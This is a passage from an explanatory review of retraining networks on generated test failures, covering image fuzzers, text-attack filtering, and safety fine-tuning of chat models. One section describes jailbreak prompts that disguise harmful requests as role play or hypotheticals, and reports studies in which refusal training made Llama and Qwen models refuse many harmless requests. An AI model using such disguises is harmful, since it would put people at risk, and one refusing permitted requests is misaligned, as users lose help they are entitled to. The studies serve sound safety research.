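*Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) reports an experiment that did measure clean accuracy. The paper introduces another generator, DeepWalk, which is designed to keep labels true by construction. DeepWalk uses generative adversarial networks to learn a separate latent space for each class, and it alters a seed by moving it within the space of its own class. For example, a dog may lie down or turn its head, but the image should still show a dog.

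The experiments compared DeepWalk with four older tools. DeepHunter and TensorFuzz limit how far an image may change, and TensorFuzz mostly adds noise. DeepSmart alters one of nine regions of the image at a time. DeepTest can rotate, shift or stretch the same image repeatedly. In these experiments it discarded an image only if the mean squared change per pixel reached 1,000, a typical change of about 32 of the 255 brightness steps. Each tool ran for four hours on CIFAR-10 and six on ImageNet. All the tools took their seeds from the training data, which rules out seed leakage.

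Yuan and his colleagues then retrained ResNet50, a 50-layer network, on each tool's failures and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. The failure counts below come from the runs guided by neuron coverage, whose counts match those reported for the retraining. Before retraining, the network scored 76.15% on ImageNet and 93.77% on CIFAR-10.

| Failures from | ImageNet failures | Accuracy after | Change | CIFAR-10 failures | Accuracy after | Change |
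|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, all | 19,679 | 83.28 | +7.13 | 4,073 | 94.07 | +0.30 |
| DeepWalk, random sample | about 7,000 | 80.75 | +4.60 | about 2,000 | 93.96 | +0.19 |
| DeepHunter | 7,455 | 78.86 | +2.71 | 2,011 | 93.86 | +0.09 |
| TensorFuzz | 783 | 78.32 | +2.17 | 40 | 93.83 | +0.06 |
| DeepSmart | 3,963 | 72.90 | −3.25 | 283 | 93.73 | −0.04 |
| DeepTest | 614 | 72.16 | −3.99 | 697 | 93.24 | −0.53 |

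Two of the tools, DeepSmart and DeepTest, made the network worse on both datasets. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to invalid inputs. DeepSmart's regional changes can break up the object in a picture, and DeepTest's repeated distortions can make it hard to recognise, so the altered images may no longer match their original labels.

### Whether lost labels explain the losses

The tools differ in much more than validity. DeepWalk found 32 times as many ImageNet failures as DeepTest, and its failures were more varied: the network's wrong answers covered 849 classes, against 306 for DeepTest. The random samples of DeepWalk's failures control for the difference in number, at least in the comparison with DeepHunter. With roughly equal numbers of failures, DeepWalk's lead over DeepHunter shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.9 on ImageNet, and to 0.1 points, or ten test images, on CIFAR-10.

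TensorFuzz and DeepTest are a better pair for judging the effect of validity, though Yuan and colleagues do not compare them in this way. On ImageNet the two tools found similar numbers of failures, 783 and 614, and the wrong answers covered 297 and 306 classes. Yet retraining on TensorFuzz's images raised accuracy by about two points, while retraining on DeepTest's lowered it by four. The number of failures and the number of classes covered cannot explain this six-point gap, so the cause is probably something about the images themselves, and DeepTest's heavy distortion is the obvious candidate. This is the best support in the data for the idea that the damage came from images that no longer matched their labels.

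DeepSmart fits the idea less well. Yuan and colleagues considered it too laborious for people to inspect the images, so they used two automatic scores. The inception score is high when a standard classifier is confident about each image and its predictions cover many classes. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is low when a collection of images has similar features to a reference collection, here the seeds. DeepTest did worst on both by a wide margin, with an inception score of 10.46 and an FID of 119.89. But DeepSmart, at 23.15 and 67.06, did slightly better than DeepHunter (21.21 and 70.13) and TensorFuzz (21.24 and 75.09), whose images raised accuracy. Neither score compares an image with its label, so DeepSmart's images may no longer match their labels despite scoring well. Still, these scores are the paper's only measurements of recognisability, and they do not predict which tools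 did harm.

The size of the ImageNet losses is a bigger problem for the false-label explanation. If every image counts equally in training, false labels should lower accuracy by no more than their number divided by the number of clean images, the ceiling worked out earlier. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so DeepTest's 614 failures could lower accuracy by at most about 0.05 points even if every label were false. The observed loss was 3.99 points, so each failure would need the weight of at least 83 ordinary images for false labels to explain it. DeepSmart's 3,963 failures could lower accuracy by at most 0.3 points, but the observed loss was 3.25.

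A smaller clean set would only partly resolve the difficulty. Yuan and colleagues say they used 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 100,000 images reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. That would make the ceilings 0.6 points for DeepTest, which is still far too low, and 4.0 for DeepSmart. However, they also say the ImageNet network's task has 1,000 classes, and wrong answers can't cover 849 classes if there are only 100. The starting accuracy of 76.15% also matches the figure that PyTorch, the software library that supplied the network, published for all 1,000 classes.

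The retraining recipe might resolve this, but Yuan and colleagues do not give the number of passes, the learning rate or the ratio of failures to original images. They describe retraining as a form of data augmentation, and in a separate experiment on spoken digits they retrained on the original data plus the failures, so they probably kept the original images here too. If they gave the failures a fixed share of each training batch, a network would see each of DeepTest's 614 images many times, which could produce a loss of four points. Fine-tuning on the failures alone could also produce it. Either way, the loss would depend heavily on the learning rate and the length of training, and a small set of images would have an unusually large influence whether or not its labels were correct.

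The gains are also hard to credit entirely to the added images. TensorFuzz's 783 images are noisy copies of pictures the network had already trained on, and a gain of 2.17 points on ImageNet's 50,000 standard test images would mean more than one additional correct answer per added image. The 83.28% reached with DeepWalk's failures is above the roughly 81% that PyTorch's developers later reached for the same network with a much longer and more elaborate training procedure. Some of the improvement probably came from further training, or from a change in the test images between the first measurement and the second. A network retrained in the same way with no added images would have shown how much. Without that baseline, the effect of each set of added images is uncertain. If further training alone added two points, for instance, TensorFuzz's images contributed almost nothing and DeepTest's lowered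 accuracy by six points.

The CIFAR-10 results are at least possible. DeepTest's 697 failures are 1.4% of the 50,000 training images, so false labels could lower accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and the measured loss was 0.53 points. To account for all of that loss, the false labels would have to be concentrated enough for at least 38% of the failures to cancel out a clean image each, which seems a lot. The changes for DeepHunter, TensorFuzz and DeepSmart are between four and nine test images out of 10,000, well within the variation normally expected from retraining the same network twice. Yuan and colleagues report a standard deviation over five runs of less than one test image, but it would be surprising if five independent retrainings agreed so closely.

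Pixel values outside the range from 0 to 255 can be ruled out as the cause, because Yuan and colleagues excluded images containing them before counting failures. They found this defect in 41% to 77% of the ImageNet images from the four older tools. On CIFAR-10 under one criterion, excluding such images cut DeepHunter's count from 18,371 to 7,446. Retraining with and without the excluded images would have been a useful fourth comparison, since it would have shown whether this defect matters.

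The experiment gives a plausible ranking, with DeepTest's images worse for the network than TensorFuzz's, but no reliable estimate of how much invalid inputs harm it.

### Keeping the original training data

The missing retraining procedure matters because researchers disagree about whether to keep the original training data or fine-tune on the new inputs alone. In *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) note that evaluations of methods for choosing retraining data have used both approaches, which makes their results hard to compare. To find out which works better, they retrained 71,280 models using six selection methods, three image datasets, two text datasets and two network designs per dataset.

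The experiments assume a developer who has a trained network and a large pool of new, unlabelled inputs but can label only a few of them. Each pool combined ordinary inputs with shifted ones (inputs from a different distribution), and the share of shifted inputs varied from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. Each method selected inputs up to a fixed budget. The network was then retrained for a few more passes, either on the selected inputs alone or on these plus the original training data. It was tested both on the original kind of data and on new data with the same mixture as the pool.

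Retraining on the original data and the selected inputs together gave better results than retraining on the selected inputs alone. This agrees with the argument that clean images keep the network from drifting. It also suggests that fine-tuning on failures alone, as Vekariya and colleagues apparently did in FuzzInsight, is the worse choice even when every label is correct. The experiment does not show that the original data protect a network against false labels, because it treats the selected inputs as correctly labelled.

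The other findings complicate the advice to discard out-of-distribution inputs. When more than 70% of the pool was shifted, choosing inputs at random worked better than all the existing selection methods. Hu and colleagues then designed a method that, like Berend's, splits the pool with an out-of-distribution detector, but keeps both parts. It picks the ordinary inputs the network is least sure about and a representative sample of the shifted ones. They report that it outperformed the existing methods by up to five times under simulated shifts, which a program creates by altering the data, and by up to 30.09% in accuracy improvement under natural shifts, which come from unaltered data collected elsewhere.

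Berend's results support dropping the unusual inputs, while Hu and colleagues found a use for them. These findings are compatible because the value of an unusual input depends on whether its label is right and on what inputs the network will later receive. Hu and colleagues tested on data that contained the same shift as the pool. If a network will have to work in fog, foggy pictures are the most useful ones to add, but a detector trained on clear weather will reject them. *Cats are not fish* itself attributes out-of-distribution errors to a lack of training data, and the obvious remedy is to add more, provided that the inputs belong to the task.

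### Filtering images before retraining

If invalid inputs do harm, a developer could remove them with a validator before retraining. Many generators, including DeepHunter, CAGFuzz and DeepTest, already contain such a check. Their developers have generally evaluated these checks by the number or appearance of the images that pass, not by retraining one network with the check and another without it. The Berend experiments come closest to this comparison, but they used a detector that was not designed to recognise invalid inputs.

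In *DEEPNAQQAL*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues trained a validator directly on human judgements. They took the failures that crowdworkers had assessed for Riccio and Tonella, and fine-tuned image networks pretrained on large general collections to predict whether people would call an image valid. Some generators had few images judged valid or few judged invalid, so they added slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of those images, keeping only copies that the classifier under test still got wrong. They compared their validator with six others, including ones based on reconstruction, on distance in feature space and on language models that can read images. Theirs agreed best with people on all three tasks, with accuracy up to 14% higher than the strongest alternative, and it also worked on images from generators it had not seen in training.

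Their experiments all concern agreement with human judgement. They did not retrain a classifier on the images that passed, so it is unknown whether the extra agreement produces a better network.

The validator may be less useful than its accuracy suggests. It learns Riccio and Tonella's definition of validity, so it accepts a house number that has changed from a 5 to a 3, although the inherited label is now false. Only 38% of the recognisable images among their SVHN failures still showed the seed's digit, so even a perfect validator of this kind would leave a retraining set in which more than 60% of the labels are false.

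Removing the false labels requires checking each image's class. A developer could ask a multimodal language model which digit an image shows, rather than whether the image is valid, and drop the image if the answer differs from the seed's label. A second, stronger classifier could do the same. Either check could also remove valid failures that it misclassifies, and those hard cases are arguably the best retraining data. Relabelling the images with the checker's answer, instead of dropping them, would keep these cases but introduce some new label errors.

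Another approach is to constrain the generator. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, the small study in which people accepted more MNIST failures under a tighter constraint on the latent vectors, reports the same tendency for two other datasets. These images had already passed an automatic screen based on the classifier's confidence and on similarity to the starting image. Without the constraint, people accepted 92% of the Fashion-MNIST clothing images but only 52% of the CIFAR-10 images. At the strictness that worked best on MNIST, they accepted 96% and 68%. Each percentage comes from 25 images, so only the large differences mean much.

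The constraint also made the accepted images more alike. The average perceptual distance between pairs, on a standard measure, fell from 0.194 to 0.152 for MNIST and from 0.424 to 0.383 for CIFAR-10. FuzzInsight's results on seed selection suggest that variety matters a lot in retraining, so a filter or constraint that improves the labels could still produce a worse retraining set. An experiment that compares filtered with unfiltered failures has to report the variety of each set as well as its size, or the effects of better labels and reduced variety will be mixed up again.

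### Varying the share of invalid images

No published experiment appears to have added a fixed number of generated images to a training set while varying the share that people had judged invalid. Berend's experiment with three groups comes closest, but it used a statistical detector instead of human judges. Hu and colleagues tested eleven mixtures, with 0 to 100% shifted images. The same design would suit this question well with invalid images instead of shifted ones.

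Such an experiment would need two series of mixtures, one with out-of-domain images and one with label-changed images, because theory predicts that label-changed images will reduce clean accuracy more. It would also need the controls missing from the DeepWalk comparison: one network retrained the same way with no added images, and another retrained with the same number of unaltered images that it has not seen before. Seed images should come from outside the test set.

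The main obstacle is the cost of human labels. Riccio and Tonella collected 500 failures for each digit task. Even if all 500 had false labels, they could lower the accuracy of a network trained on MNIST's 60,000 images by no more than 0.8 points, which would be hard to distinguish from chance on a single network. This limit depends on the ratio of false labels to clean images, so a researcher could use fewer clean images instead of paying for more labels. With 6,000 clean digits, the same 500 failures could lower accuracy by up to 8 points. But a network trained on so little data would start from a lower accuracy, and the results might not carry over to a full-sized training set.

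It would still be an easy first test of the local-majority account. All the digit seeds in that collection were 5s, so every false label is a 5 on an image of something else. If the account is right, the retrained network would start to classify certain real 3s, 6s or 8s as 5s, and this confusion would be simple to recognise.

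## Text experiments, from sentence classifiers to language models

Researchers have retrained a text classifier on generated sentences that had passed a quality filter, and again on the same number of unfiltered ones. This comparison is missing for images. Many generated sentences need to be filtered out, because small edits to a sentence easily change its label. An image generator can alter every pixel imperceptibly, but a text generator has to replace, add or remove whole characters or words.

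*AEON* (2022), by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, measured how often testing tools count a classifier's correct answers as failures, and how this affects retraining. In one example, a tool replaced "powerful" with "terrible" in the film review "The result is a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking". A sentiment classifier correctly labelled the new sentence negative, but this counted as a failure because the original review was positive. Retraining on the new sentence with the original label would teach the classifier that "terrible" is praise.

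Part of the cause is that many tools choose replacement words by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts, as opposites often do, get similar embeddings. In BERT, a language model that was standard at the time, "accept" and "reject" have a cosine similarity of 0.846, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. As with images, the search then makes the problem worse because it keeps only the edits that change the classifier's answer.

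### How many generated sentences keep a true label

Huang and colleagues ran four generators on BERT classifiers for five datasets. Three search for word swaps that cause an error, and the fourth, CheckList, makes simple changes such as expanding contractions or replacing names. The tasks were judging whether a review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether two questions mean the same thing. The generators produced 8,000 sentences, and the classifiers' answers differed from the inherited label on 3,262 of them.

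The researchers drew 100 of these failures at random from each dataset and showed each failure to three people with a university degree and English as their first language. These assessors classified each sentence themselves and rated from 1 to 5 how natural it was and how well it kept the original's meaning. Two annotators with research experience rechecked the doubtful cases.

For 44% of the failures, the label that most assessors chose differed from the inherited one. The assessors found that 71% had changed the meaning and 57% read unnaturally, and only 15% had neither problem. At least 27% therefore changed the meaning but not the label, so they are poor paraphrases but still usable for training.

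The paper also states that only 1,435 of the 8,000 sentences triggered real errors. But 1,435 is 44% of 3,262, so it is the estimated number of false alarms, and the estimate for real errors should be about 1,827. The 44% is an average over very different tools and tasks. The image generators also varied widely, from almost no false labels to more than 90%.

### How AEON scores a sentence

AEON is a program that gives each generated sentence one score for meaning and another for naturalness. To score meaning, it finds the words that differ from the original and takes a short stretch of text around each of them. It then uses BERT's embeddings to compute the cosine similarity between each stretch and its counterpart in the original, and between the two whole texts. The score is:

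meaning = 0.1 · (lowest stretch similarity) + 0.2 · (average stretch similarity) + 0.7 · (whole-text similarity)

Comparing short stretches of text keeps a single bad word swap from being averaged out over a long sentence. The surrounding words also help distinguish between a word's meanings. For example, one tool changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted" in a question about an iPhone, using a synonym that fits only the legal sense of "charged".

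To score naturalness, AEON hides each word in turn and records the probability BERT gives it. The score is 0.6 times the lowest probability plus 0.4 times the average. AEON rejects the "terrible" review because its meaning score of 0.58 is below the cutoff of 0.87 for sentiment tasks. Its naturalness score of 0.22 just passes the cutoff of 0.21.

Given one sentence that people said had kept its meaning and one that they said had not, AEON ranks the two correctly about 74% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Filtering with both cutoffs reduced the share of false labels from 44% of all sentences to 26.2% of those that remained. Huang and colleagues appear to have chosen the cutoffs on the same 500 sentences, so the reduction may be smaller on new ones.

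One method that Huang and colleagues compared with AEON counts the neurons that are among the most active in their layer for the generated sentence but not for the original. On the question pairs, this count detected changes of meaning better than AEON did (76% correct rankings against 63%). If new neuron activity often indicates a changed meaning, a generator that seeks higher coverage may produce more sentences with false labels.

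### Retraining with and without the filter

For the retraining experiment, Huang and colleagues used BERT and MR, a dataset of short film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes. They generated sentences from the training reviews, which avoids seed leakage, and kept those that the model misclassified. They then added failures equal to 5% to 25% of the original training data, chosen either at random or by highest AEON score. They measured clean accuracy on the MR test set, and robustness by the success rate of PWWS, an attack that swaps words for synonyms and was not one of the four generators.

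Training on a small number of sentences, chosen either by AEON or at random, improved the classifiers' accuracy and robustness. As the number grew, both measures dropped quickly for the randomly chosen sentences. The classifiers trained on AEON's choices did better at every amount.

Unfiltered sentences helped less, and beyond a certain point adding more of them lowered accuracy. It is less certain whether they left the classifier worse than one trained with no added sentences. Huang and colleagues write that low-quality sentences can easily hurt a model, but the decline they describe follows an early gain, and they present the results as curves without stating the size of either.

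Enough sentences were added for false labels to matter. If the failures from MR had the average false-label rate of 44%, adding 25% unfiltered sentences would put 11 false labels beside every 100 original reviews, compared with 4 per 100 in the worked example with digits. However, AEON's ranking favours fluent sentences that stay close to the original, so the experiment can't separate the harm done by false labels from that done by broken grammar or large edits. Ranking the sentences by human labels alone would have isolated the effect of the labels.

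The robustness result has a similar weakness, because PWWS can also change a sentence's meaning. The classifier may therefore have been right on some of the inputs counted as successful attacks. Huang and colleagues also do not report how much the results varied between training runs, and this variation can be large for this model and dataset.

### Stricter rules for generated text

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two word-swapping attacks whose inventors claimed that the edits preserve meaning. People rated whether the meaning had been preserved on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reported that examples from most attacks fooled their target classifiers but were often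 unnatural and did not properly preserve the original label.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the whole texts, and rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors. They set both similarity limits by asking people which edits kept the meaning. Average ratings of how well the edits kept the meaning rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

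Most of TextFooler's successes had depended on loose synonyms. Dropping only the word-similarity rule brought the success rate back up to between 53% and 87%, while dropping only the grammar check changed it by less than two points. Some of the lost successes may still have had correct labels, because Morris and colleagues asked about meaning, and the assessors in the AEON study found many sentences whose meaning had changed but whose label had not. The word-similarity rule is so strict that it probably also rejects valid failures.

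They tested retraining by attacking the 9,595 training reviews in MR, which gave 7,382 failures under TextFooler's original rules and 825 under the strict ones. They added each set to a separate copy of the training data and fine-tuned BERT on each copy for ten passes, repeating the training from five random starts. Adding the failures found under the original rules lowered accuracy on the test reviews, and adding those found under the strict rules raised it slightly, but neither effect was large. They then attacked the retrained models, starting from 1,000 test reviews, and found no significant change in robustness with either set.

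Because the loose set was nine times larger, the experiment does not show whether quality or quantity caused the difference in accuracy. If 44% of the 7,382 failures had false labels, there would have been about 3,250 false labels beside 9,595 true ones, and accuracy could in theory have fallen by up to 34 points. The actual loss was much smaller, possibly because the model learned to tell generated reviews from real ones, as could happen with digits. People could do so 69% of the time, and TextFooler and GeneticAttack made mistakes that human writers seldom make, such as putting "a" before a plural.

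The finding on robustness agrees with *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced GeneticAttack and reported that adversarial training did not improve robustness. The TextFooler paper, however, reported a gain. Morris and colleagues saw large differences in robustness between random starts, and even between passes of the same run, and suggest that that gain may have come from training only one model.

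In *TestAug*, Yang, Haque and colleagues (2022) generated sentences with GPT-3, a large language model, instead of editing existing ones. They gave GPT-3 a description of a test, such as a negative sentence that contains a negated positive word, and a few examples to imitate. Each sentence's label comes from the description, so a sentence that doesn't fit the description can get a false label. For example, one test called for sentences in which the writer had expected something bad and found it neutral, but GPT-3 wrote "This food isn't bad, but I wasn't expecting much."

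To catch such cases, two of the researchers labelled a sample of sentences for each test as valid or invalid. For tests where GPT-3 often made mistakes, they collected at least 100 examples of each kind and fine-tuned a classifier to reject the invalid ones. The classifier learned to detect whether a sentence fits its intended label, which the distribution checks used for images do not do. Its accuracy was at least 90% on sentiment and paraphrase tests and at least 80% on inference tests.

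Yang and colleagues also tested retraining, but only to compare TestAug with CheckList's hand-written tests. They combined some sentences from each into a test set, then fine-tuned one copy of each model on the remaining TestAug sentences and another on the remaining CheckList sentences. On the test set, a BERT model for detecting paraphrases got 36.0% wrong before fine-tuning, 6.2% after training on CheckList's sentences, and 0.5% after training on TestAug's. For sentiment, the error rates after the two kinds of training were close, at 9.0% and 8.3%.

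Some of the held-out sentences came from TestAug itself, so part of its lead is accuracy on sentences from the same generator that produced its training data. The main results do not include accuracy on ordinary data after fine-tuning. The researchers also never retrained on the sentences the classifier rejected, so the experiment does not show whether the filter affected the repair.

### Language models trained to refuse attack prompts

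Developers of chat models use a similar loop for safety. Attack prompts, often called jailbreaks, disguise a harmful request, for example as role play or a hypothetical question, so that the model answers it instead of refusing. Developers collect or generate prompts that succeed, pair them with safe replies, and fine-tune the model on the pairs.

Here the label records whether a request is harmful, and the expected output depends on it. A harmless prompt labelled harmful corresponds to a label-changed input, and refusing harmless requests corresponds to losing clean accuracy. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. If a generator added the word "process" to a question about killing a snake and kept the label "harmful", training on the result would teach the model to refuse a programming question.

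Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured both attack success and wrongful refusal. They took 5,000 attack prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection and sampled 64 replies to each from the 8-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. Each reply was labeled harmful or safe by a vote of three classifiers. The researchers kept the prompts that drew both harmful and safe replies, which left 2,388 for the larger model and 2,488 for the smaller. They used one of the model's own safe replies as the training target for each prompt.

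They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the half of these prompts that had most often drawn harmful replies, and another on a random half. They trained a third copy, the control, on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts. They also trained two more copies, one on each of the same two halves, alternating those prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like attacks. The table shows the percentage of WildJailbreak's test attacks that succeeded and the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused.

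| Trained on | 8B: attacks succeed | 8B: refuses attack-like harmless | 8B: refuses plain harmless | 3B: attacks succeed | 3B: refuses attack-like harmless | 3B: refuses plain harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts (control) | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| Hardest attacks | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
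| Random attacks | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| Hardest attacks and harmless look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| Random attacks and harmless look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

Training on attacks alone nearly stopped the attacks, but it also made the models refuse most harmless prompts that resembled an attack and about a third to a half of plain ones. The control shows that fine-tuning itself did not cause these refusals. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data reversed much of the damage, but it raised attack success by 2 to 6 percentage points in every run. Gupta and colleagues call these mixed runs strictly better, but a developer still has to choose between blocking more attacks and refusing fewer harmless prompts.

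The smaller differences are less reliable. Fine-tuning the 3B model on harmless prompts alone lowered attack success by 8 points, so the gap of about 3 points between the hardest and the random half could be chance, as each appears to have been run only once. All the results come from one family of small models. The smaller model refused more harmless prompts after the same training, which could mean that limited capacity makes it harder to learn to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

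In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied which harmless data limits the damage. They started from versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 that other developers had modified to stop refusing, and fine-tuned them on a fixed set of harmful requests paired with refusals. The study tests refusal training in general, because these requests were not generated attacks. They added either about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset or 248 harmless prompts made by removing the harmful part from the harmful requests. The table averages their results over three sets of harmful requests and five sets of harmless ones.

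| Harmless data used in training | Llama 3: harmful requests answered | Llama 3: harmless requests refused | Qwen2.5: harmful requests answered | Qwen2.5: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 83.4 | 6.5 | 85.5 | 3.9 |
| 22,000 ordinary instructions | 0.5 | 89.6 | 0.3 | 67.5 |
| 248 matched prompts | 4.4 | 28.5 | 3.2 | 28.5 |

The Llama model refused 96% of the school mathematics problems in one test set with ordinary instructions, and 1% with the matched prompts. On average, refusal in Xue and colleagues' results was more than four times its original level for Llama and seven times for Qwen, although they write that their method brought it below that level. They counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained stock phrases such as an apology, so the percentages are approximate. Even so, a few hundred harmless prompts close to the harmful ones protected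 the models far better than thousands of unrelated ones.

### Where the analogy with false labels fails

In both experiments, training on data whose labels were nearly all correct taught the models to refuse harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues kept a prompt only if the classifiers judged at least one reply to it harmful, and the hardest half drew such replies in at least 9% of samples, so few of those prompts can have been harmless. Neither study deliberately added harmless prompts falsely labeled "harmful", so the results don't measure the damage that such labels would do. They show that wrongful refusal is not by itself a sign of invalid training data.

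Fine-tuning on failures alone is a better comparison from the image experiments. When every training prompt looks like an attack and every reply is safe, the model can reduce its loss by refusing anything that looks similar. Xue and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4o to rewrite the harmful training requests as harmless ones, such as changing a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to one about opening it legally. The Llama model refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before training. After training on the harmful requests alone, it refused all the rewritten requests and 96% of looser versions that kept only the general topic. When training put a weight of 0.2 on the harmful requests and 0.8 on harmless data, it refused 71% of the rewritten requests and 45% of the looser versions.

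According to Xue and colleagues, a harmful request contains harmless parts, such as "can you help me" or a mention of making a video, and the model learns to associate these with refusing too. This happens without any local majority of false labels, and the refusals can extend to unrelated mathematics problems.

Chat models also differ from classifiers in that they output text rather than a class. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the replies in safety training data into a statement of refusal and an explanation of why the request is a problem. Models trained only on the explanations refused fewer harmless requests, and safety rarely declined. A developer can therefore fix some wrongful refusals by changing the training reply while keeping the prompt and its label, which is not possible for a classifier that outputs only "4" or "9".

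Many requests also have no single true label, because the same words can come from someone with good or bad intentions. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that models need to learn to resolve this ambiguity by reasoning through the unsafe reading without letting it determine the answer. Human assessors can usually agree on whether a picture shows a 5, but a harm classifier's label for an ambiguous request may reflect a policy choice.

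The two kinds of labelling error also have different consequences. To reduce wrongful refusals, developers now generate harmless prompts that look harmful. *FalseReject* (2025) provides about 16,000 of them and reports that training on them reduces unnecessary refusals while preserving general language ability. If a prompt in such data is actually harmful, training on it teaches the model to help with a harmful request, which may be worse than an unnecessary refusal. To guard against this, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) removes generated prompts that WildGuard, an automatic harm classifier, labels as harmful, and those for which the model being trained did not produce a verified helpful reply.

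The second filter can discard the harmless prompts that the model refuses most persistently, which are the failures that most need fixing. Gupta and colleagues used a similar rule, which dropped the roughly 9% of harmless look-alikes that the larger model refused in all four attempts. They suggest that a stronger model could write the missing replies for the attack prompts they dropped, and the same approach might work for harmless prompts.

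Comparisons between finished models suggest that safer models don't necessarily refuse more harmless requests. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often 21 models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One of them, Airavata, refused about 41% of harmless requests and still complied with about 12% of harmful ones. Because these models differ in training data, methods and size, the result is weak evidence about what happens when a developer adds more attack prompts to one model's training. But it does show that a high refusal rate is poor evidence that the attack prompts used in training have made a model safer.

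## Adversarial and corruption training as evidence on a larger scale

Machine-learning researchers have long trained image networks on altered images, often with larger networks and datasets than studies of test generators use. In adversarial training, a gradient-based attack alters the images to fool the network. In corruption training, the images have noise, blur or other ordinary distortions. The labels in these experiments are mostly correct, so the results help separate the effects of retraining from those of invalid inputs. The main exception is a set of experiments on MNIST, where some changes within the attack's size limit turn one digit into another.

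### Generating new failures at every step

A test generator usually collects failures from one fixed network, and the developer then trains on that collection. In adversarial training, the search for failures is part of the training itself. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes it as a minimisation problem with a maximisation problem inside it:

min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ [ max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ], where δ changes no pixel by more than ε

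For each training image xᵢ, the inner step searches for the change δ that raises the loss most. PGD approximates this change, often in five or ten gradient steps. The outer step adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the altered images. Because this update changes the network slightly, the attack starts again for the next batch.

The attack therefore always targets the current network and produces a new altered copy of every training image in each pass through the data. Because the search looks for a high loss rather than an error, the network also trains on altered images that it still classifies correctly. In the basic version, the altered images replace all the clean ones. The final test is also stricter than in most generator papers. Researchers run a new attack on the finished network, starting from test images, whereas the held-out failures in FuzzInsight targeted the network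 before retraining.

Each attack step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training update, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as much compute. The altered image keeps its seed's label, as with a test generator, and the limit ε takes the place of a validator.

### The cost in clean accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured how this training affects accuracy on clean images. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several values of ε, either on altered images alone or on equal numbers of altered and clean ones. A network with ordinary training scored 92.20% on clean images and less than 1% under attack at every value of ε.

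| Limit ε (of 255 brightness steps) | Altered images only: clean accuracy | Altered images only: accuracy under attack | Half clean: clean accuracy | Half clean: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.64 | 69.92 | 90.13 | 69.10 |
| 4 | 86.54 | 57.79 | 88.27 | 55.60 |
| 8 | 79.57 | 41.93 | 84.72 | 37.56 |

At the largest limit on the size of the changes, the network's accuracy rose 42 points under attack and fell 12.6 points on clean images. Including clean images in training recovered about five of the lost points but reduced the gain under attack by four. Changes this small rarely alter an image's true class, so false labels are unlikely to explain the loss on clean images.

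The drop in clean accuracy was much smaller on MNIST, from 99.31% to 97.37% when perturbations were limited to 0.3 of the brightness range, and there was no drop at a limit of 0.1. When the training set was small, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, particularly on MNIST. As Tsipras and colleagues added data, this gain shrank and eventually became a loss.

They argue that some loss may be unavoidable. In their example, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label with probability p, say 95%, and a large number of weak features each lean towards the label by a small amount η. Averaging the weak features gives the right answer more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on them. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η reverses the lean of all the weak features, while the strong feature hardly moves. They prove that for any classifier with an error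 rate of r on clean inputs:

accuracy under attack ≤ r · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can score at most 19% under attack. To do well under attack, it has to use the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%. More data would not remove this trade-off, whereas the loss of accuracy that Raghunathan and colleagues describe comes from having too little data.

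*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this model does not produce proper adversarial examples. The objection has some force. With η = 3/√d, where d is the number of weak features, someone who knew the exact distribution and saw only an attacked input would assign it to the other class more than 99% of the time. Attacked inputs are statistically closer to label-changed inputs than to harmless variations, so it is less surprising that no classifier handles both original and attacked inputs well.

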